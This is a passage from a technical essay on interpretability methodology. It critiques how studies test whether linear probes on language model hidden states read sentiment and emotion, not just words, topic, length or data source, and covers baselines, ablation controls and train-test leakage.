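| Word counts weighted by rarity (TF-IDF) | 54.6% |
| Probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The starting vectors and the word counts perform almost equally well, as expected from the formula. Word counts alone achieve 83% of the layer-11 probe's advantage over guessing. The probe's remaining nine-point lead is about 3.7 standard errors with about 800 test texts, so it is unlikely to be chance. Similarity between related words can't fully explain the lead, because the starting vectors also contain that information. The model apparently combines words in a way that helps the probe, but the combination could reflect the type of situation as much as the emotion.

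A probe that is only as accurate as a word-count baseline isn't necessarily reading words, since the two could get the same number of texts right for different reasons. Comparing which texts each one misclassifies would be more informative, especially on texts where the word counts indicate the wrong sentiment.

*A Shared Valence Axis* derives a sentiment direction from nine short emotional stories. Replacing all the content words in these stories with invented words, while keeping the grammar, lowers the resulting direction's AUROC on SST-2 from above 0.83 to about 0.52. This rules out the stories' template and grammar as the source of the signal. The paper concludes that the signal lies in semantic content, but the replacement also removed the emotional words, so the test can't separate a story's meaning from its vocabulary.

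Another baseline is a probe on a model with the same architecture but random weights. It tests whether the model's training contributed anything, but it can score surprisingly high. Each word still has its own random starting vector, so a probe on the average of these vectors can learn a score for each word. The untrained model's attention layers may also preserve some information about word order. If a probe scores higher on the trained model than on the untrained one, the trained model has learned something useful for the task, but possibly only which words are similar.

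### What do the probes on the Emotion dataset read?

On the six-emotion Twitter data, Di Palma and colleagues' best probe of the 8B Llama model pooled the states at layer 0 and scored 86.85%, against 68.85% for the best final-token probe. These pooled states may be little more than a list of each message's words, which could be enough to predict the writers' hashtags. Layer 0 is almost certainly the output of the first layer, though, where attention has had one chance to combine words. Di Palma and colleagues report a classifier size of 743 million parameters, which matches the model's lookup table of starting vectors (128,256 × 4,096 entries, or about 525 million) plus one layer (about 218 million).

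Di Palma and colleagues compared their probes with prompting and with two fine-tuned models, but not with a classifier based on word counts. DeBERTa V3 Large, one of the fine-tuned models, reached 87.65%, classifying only 16 more of the 2,000 messages correctly than the pooled probe after one Llama layer. If a much deeper network adds so little, the labels can probably be predicted mostly from individual words or short phrases, to the extent that they can be predicted at all. Training a TF-IDF classifier on the same 6,000 messages would test this in minutes.

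If it scored around 85%, pooling's 18-point lead would mainly show that an average over tokens preserves more information about the words than the final token does. That would still be useful to anyone who wants to predict the hashtags, but it would be poor evidence that the first layer represents emotion in any deeper sense.

### Small edits that reverse the sentiment

Matched texts can separate sentiment from topic. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people revise IMDb reviews to reverse the sentiment while changing as little else as possible. Gardner and colleagues (2020) used the same idea for contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer.

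For an original with hidden state $h$ and a revised text with hidden state $h'$, a linear probe's score changes by

$$w \cdot (h' - h)$$

Features that the two texts share, such as genre, length or the director's name, contribute little to the difference between their scores, so a probe that relies on them gives both texts nearly the same score.

The best figure to report is how often the probe classifies both texts in a pair correctly. A probe that detects only topic gives both texts the same label, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy is 50%, but it gets both right in 0% of pairs. A probe that guesses at random also has 50% accuracy, but it gets both right in 25% of pairs.

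Passing these tests rules out topic and length as the main signals, but not vocabulary. People often reverse a review by replacing "great" with "terrible", and simply counting positive and negative words would detect that change. Tigges and colleagues' pairs of toy reviews have the same limit, because the two reviews in each pair are equal in length and differ only in emotional words.

Negation is a better test of whether the probe reads more than individual words. "The film is never dull" and "The film is dull" differ by one word that has little sentiment of its own, so a bag-of-words classifier trained on ordinary reviews should do poorly on a balanced set of such pairs with many different adjectives. In Tigges and colleagues' 27 negation examples, the sentiment activation usually changed sign between early and late layers of GPT-2 small. This is encouraging, but 27 examples are too few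 to estimate a failure rate.

Sarcasm, as in "Great, another sequel", reverses the sentiment without any negation, but the results are harder to interpret. If a probe classifies the sentence as positive, either the probe or the language model could have failed to detect the sarcasm. Asking the model about the same sentences helps. If its answers identify the sarcasm but a probe applied without the question doesn't detect it, the information may be somewhere else in the model or may only appear after the question.

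Labels for mixed reviews can be unreliable, because a person might call "Lovely but slow" positive or negative depending on what they want from a film. Instead of comparing the probe's score with a label, one could test whether stronger praise raises the score and a stronger complaint lowers it. For example, "Lovely but painfully slow" should score lower than "Lovely but a little slow".

### Texts without emotion words

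*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) argues that a probe trained on texts full of emotion words may find only the model's representation of those words rather than of the emotion itself. Distinguishing the two requires texts that convey an emotion without naming it.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, wrote 96 such texts for eight emotions. One about grief describes a table set for two, an untouched plate, a photo and a small urn. The comparison set has 80 crowdsourced texts that contain emotion words. Keeman trained eight-class probes on six Llama and Gemma models and tested them both within each set and across the sets. The AUROCs at the best layer were:

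| Model | Without words, trained on same set | Without words, trained on other set | With words, trained on same set | With words, trained on other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.999 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B base | 0.954 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 0.981 | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| Llama 8B base | 0.988 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 0.987 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
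| Gemma 9B base | 0.989 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

A probe that had learned only emotion words would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on texts without them. (Keeman gives chance as 12.5%, which is correct for accuracy with eight classes but not for AUROC.) The actual scores of 0.81 to 0.94 are good evidence, even in the smallest model, against the simplest alternative explanation, that the probes detect only emotion words.

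Keeman also notes that probes transfer better from texts without emotion words to texts with them than the reverse, and takes this to mean that texts without emotion words give a purer emotion signal. But much of the asymmetry may arise because texts with emotion words are easier for probes. In the 8B and 9B models, transferred probes lose 0.046 to 0.066 in one direction and 0.042 to 0.053 in the other, compared with a probe trained on the same set. By this measure, the asymmetry is clear only in the 1B models.

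A separate probe distinguished the emotional texts from 96 neutral ones on the same topics with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model. Because the emotional stories might be more vivid, Keeman also tested the probe on 24 neutral stories with similar detail, length and sentence structure. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional. However, a probe can detect that a text is emotional without being able to tell praise from complaint, so this result provides little evidence about polarity.

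The check for emotional vocabulary was also fairly weak because it used fixed lists of about 20 to 25 words for each of six emotions, plus lists of generally positive and negative words. The word "urn" is a strong sign of grief, but it isn't on any ordinary list of emotion words. A word-count classifier trained on the 96 texts could learn such clues.

For each emotion, Keeman wrote four texts in each of three topic areas. The grief texts, for example, concern a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. Training a probe on two topic areas for each emotion and testing it on the third would be a stricter test than dividing the texts at random. If the probe had only learned to detect words like "urn" or "funeral", it would fail on grief over a career.

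### Length, topic and source

Balancing the classes removes a known shortcut, such as review length. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 long reviews, 700 of them negative, and 1,000 short reviews, 700 of them positive. Guessing from length alone is then right 70% of the time. Keeping 300 positive and 300 negative reviews of each length reduces this to 50% but discards 40% of the data.

One can check whether a probe relies on review length, without discarding any data, by measuring AUROC separately among long and short reviews. A probe that reads only length will score about 0.5 within each group if the group covers a narrow enough range of lengths. It is even easier to train a classifier on length alone, which shows how well length could predict sentiment.

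Topic needs the same treatment. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a good example of topic passing for emotion. The paper examined the sparse autoencoder features that best identified three emotions in a Llama model and looked at which words each feature makes the model more likely to produce:

- The "boredom" feature promoted "wait", "waiting" and "patience".
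- The "excitement" feature promoted "festival", "concert", "music" and "camping".
- The "confusion" feature promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk".

These features detected scenes in which the emotions tend to occur, so the "excitement" feature might well respond to text about a bored person at a festival.

In film reviews, a film's title and characters can also predict the label, because most reviews of a well-liked film are positive. The official IMDb training and test sets have no films in common for this reason. Mixing the two sets and splitting them again at random removes this protection.

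In four of the six models that Keeman tested, the hidden states clustered more by which of the two sets a text came from than by its emotion. If all the positive texts in a dataset came from one website and all the negative ones from another, a probe could score very well by detecting the website.

Several of the other concepts in POOLBENCH have this flaw. For academic tone, Agarwal took the positive passages from research abstracts and the negative ones from Reddit. For bureaucratic language, the positive passages are summaries of US bills and the negative ones are Yelp reviews. The source predicts the label perfectly, which makes it easier for the probe to learn the source, although Agarwal says that separate sources prevent this. The nearly perfect AUROCs for these concepts could therefore come from subject matter or formatting. The sentiment scores don't have this problem, since both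 classes come from IMDb.

Balancing works only for properties that someone has thought of and can measure. A dataset balanced by length, genre and website may still have more exclamation marks in one class.

### Does removing the direction settle it?

Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the direction. The earlier finding that commas matter to the model's answers was based on this test. If accuracy drops after ablation, the direction is relevant to the output, but the drop doesn't identify what the direction represents.

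For example, suppose sentiment lies along (1, 0) and talk of awards lies along (0.8, 0.6). Setting the first entry to zero removes the sentiment component, but it also shrinks the awards vector to (0, 0.6), which has 36% of its original squared length. If the model had been using talk of awards to predict the verdict, its accuracy could fall because that vector shrank.

Khan and colleagues show how much the choice of control matters here. They derived eight emotion directions from Reddit comments and removed the subspace that these directions span, which has at most seven dimensions. The models then classified 600 tweets as positive or negative:

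| | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| Drop after removing the emotion subspace | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Drop after removing random subspaces of seven dimensions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Share of squared length removed, emotion subspace | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Share of squared length removed, random subspaces | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Extra drop from the emotion subspace at equal size of change | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

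Khan and colleagues compared removing the emotion subspace with removing a random one, scaling down the first removal so that both changed the hidden states equally. Removing the emotion subspace then lowered accuracy by only one to two and a half points more, or about 7 to 14 tweets out of 600. Without the scaling, the emotion subspace looked at least ten times as important as the random one, but removing it also changed the hidden states much more.

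The equal-size comparison is also biased. The squared length removed grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching the random control means removing only about 41% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. The last row therefore understates how much the models depend on the whole subspace, and the second row may overstate it.

The evidence is also weaker for the larger model and for film reviews. After correction for eight comparisons, the effect in the 3B model was barely significant by one method and not significant by another. On the film reviews in SST-2, the extra drops were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction.

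Even if removing the emotion subspace had a large and reliable effect, that wouldn't show that the model uses emotion specifically. For tweets, the subspace contains 57% to 67% of the squared length of the mean-difference sentiment direction, compared with about 1% or less for a random subspace, so removing it also removes much of the ordinary sentiment direction. Khan and colleagues therefore don't claim a uniquely emotional mechanism.

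Ablation can also miss information, because the model may hold copies of it elsewhere. One can keep training new probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance, but each removal also deletes more unrelated information.

Removing a single sparse autoencoder feature can also introduce an error into the hidden state, because several features can jointly rebuild one part of it while their other parts cancel out. Suppose two features contribute (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which add up to (2, 0). Removing the first leaves (1, −0.5), so the second entry changes from 0 to −0.5. Delisle and Tan found that such damage is common among the features with the largest ablation effects. In four models, 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing such a feature remained even when they kept its contribution to the first principal component. A feature can therefore look vital to the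 model's answer when removing it has mainly disturbed this cancellation.

Steering experiments, which add a direction to the hidden states, also need random controls. In one test from *Compositional Literary Primitives*, steering with a randomly chosen feature produced incoherent text, and a panel of five language models labelled the text "confusion" in six of seven cases. Without that control, someone running a steering experiment might have concluded that the feature represents confusion.

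### Choosing on test data, and duplicates

Even a well-designed control gives a wrong result if the test data have influenced the probe. This most often happens when researchers choose the layer, classifier or pooling method by its test score, which slightly inflated the pooled scores in the earlier comparison of Llama models.

Bollepally and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation on the training texts and used the test texts only once, so the test score could not influence the choice. The chosen probe scored 65.6% in cross-validation and 63.6% on the test set. With 800 texts, a drop of this size could be chance, but choosing the best of 29 levels would also produce one. Khan and colleagues were stricter and chose their layers without any sentiment labels, by how well the emotion directions recognised emotions in other datasets. However, they had looked at some of their tweets earlier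 in the project, so they call the results on those tweets exploratory.

Texts that appear in both the training and test sets also inflate a probe's score. Suppose 5% of the test texts are duplicates, and the probe gets all of these right but only 90% of the others. Its accuracy is then 90.5% instead of 90%. That half-point gain is close to the 0.7 points by which pooling beats the final token on SST-2.

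Agarwal removed 329 duplicates within classes and 87 passages that appeared in both the training and test data. The search compared MD5 hashes, which are short codes computed from the full text. Changing even one character gives a different code, so the search can find exact copies but not the thousands of lightly edited copies that POOLBENCH contains by design.

### When a matched pair is split between training and test

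These edited copies probably also explain why some POOLBENCH concepts score below chance. Seven of the 17 concepts use them, and four of those seven have average AUROCs of 0.389 (causation), 0.405 (hedging), 0.408 (contrast) and 0.412 (legal formality). A small example shows how separating a passage from its copy could produce such scores.

Take two passages, A about physics and B about cooking. The first entry of the hidden state represents the subject, and the second is 1 if the passage contains hedging words and 0 if it doesn't. The training set contains A with hedging and B without it. The mean-difference direction is then (4, 1) − (−4, 0) = (8, 1), and the four scores are:

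| Passage | Hidden state | Role | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with hedging | (4, 1) | Training, positive | 33 |
| A without hedging | (4, 0) | Test, negative | 32 |
| B with hedging | (−4, 1) | Test, positive | −31 |
| B without hedging | (−4, 0) | Training, negative | −32 |

The probe has learned to associate physics with hedging, so it ranks the test passages in reverse order and has an AUROC of 0. If both versions of A were in the training set instead, the direction would be (0, 1), and the probe would rank the two versions of B correctly.

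With five random folds, about 80% of the test passages would have their partner in the training set. Each passage has little influence on an average over 560, so the effect is much weaker than in the example, but even a weak effect can matter. By a rough calculation, a mean-difference probe would score about 0.40 if the edited words had no effect on the activations and the passages varied equally along about a dozen independent directions.

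This explanation is an inference that only the code could confirm. If the program took the positive and negative passages in the same order and didn't shuffle them, most pairs would have stayed in the same fold by accident.

Another of Agarwal's results fits the explanation. On the concepts where the linear probe scores below chance, a small neural network scored 0.008 to 0.18 lower. Agarwal attributes this to overfitting on concepts that the models barely represent. But overfitting alone should move scores towards 0.5, whereas memorising passages whose partners are in the test set would move them further below 0.5.

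Frustration and conditional statements also use edited pairs, but their average AUROCs are between 0.70 and 0.90. This is consistent with the explanation if the edits change the hidden states more for these concepts. In the example, if the second entry is $k$ instead of 1 when a passage contains hedging, the direction becomes $(8, k)$. The positive test passage then scores $k^2 - 32$ and the negative one still scores 32, so the order is correct once $k$ exceeds 8. A strong enough signal outweighs the effect of the split pairs, though the reported AUROC would still be too low.

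Since Agarwal released the hidden states, anyone can assign each original passage and its edited copy to the same fold and retrain the probes without running the language models again. If the scores rise to 0.5 or above, splitting the pairs across folds caused the lower scores.

The counterfactual IMDb reviews are paired, unlike POOLBENCH's own, so a random split could cause the same error. The phrases in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank carry a related risk. If "lovely" is in the training set and "slow but lovely" from the same sentence is in the test set, the probe has been trained on part of the test example, so all phrases from one sentence should go into the same fold.
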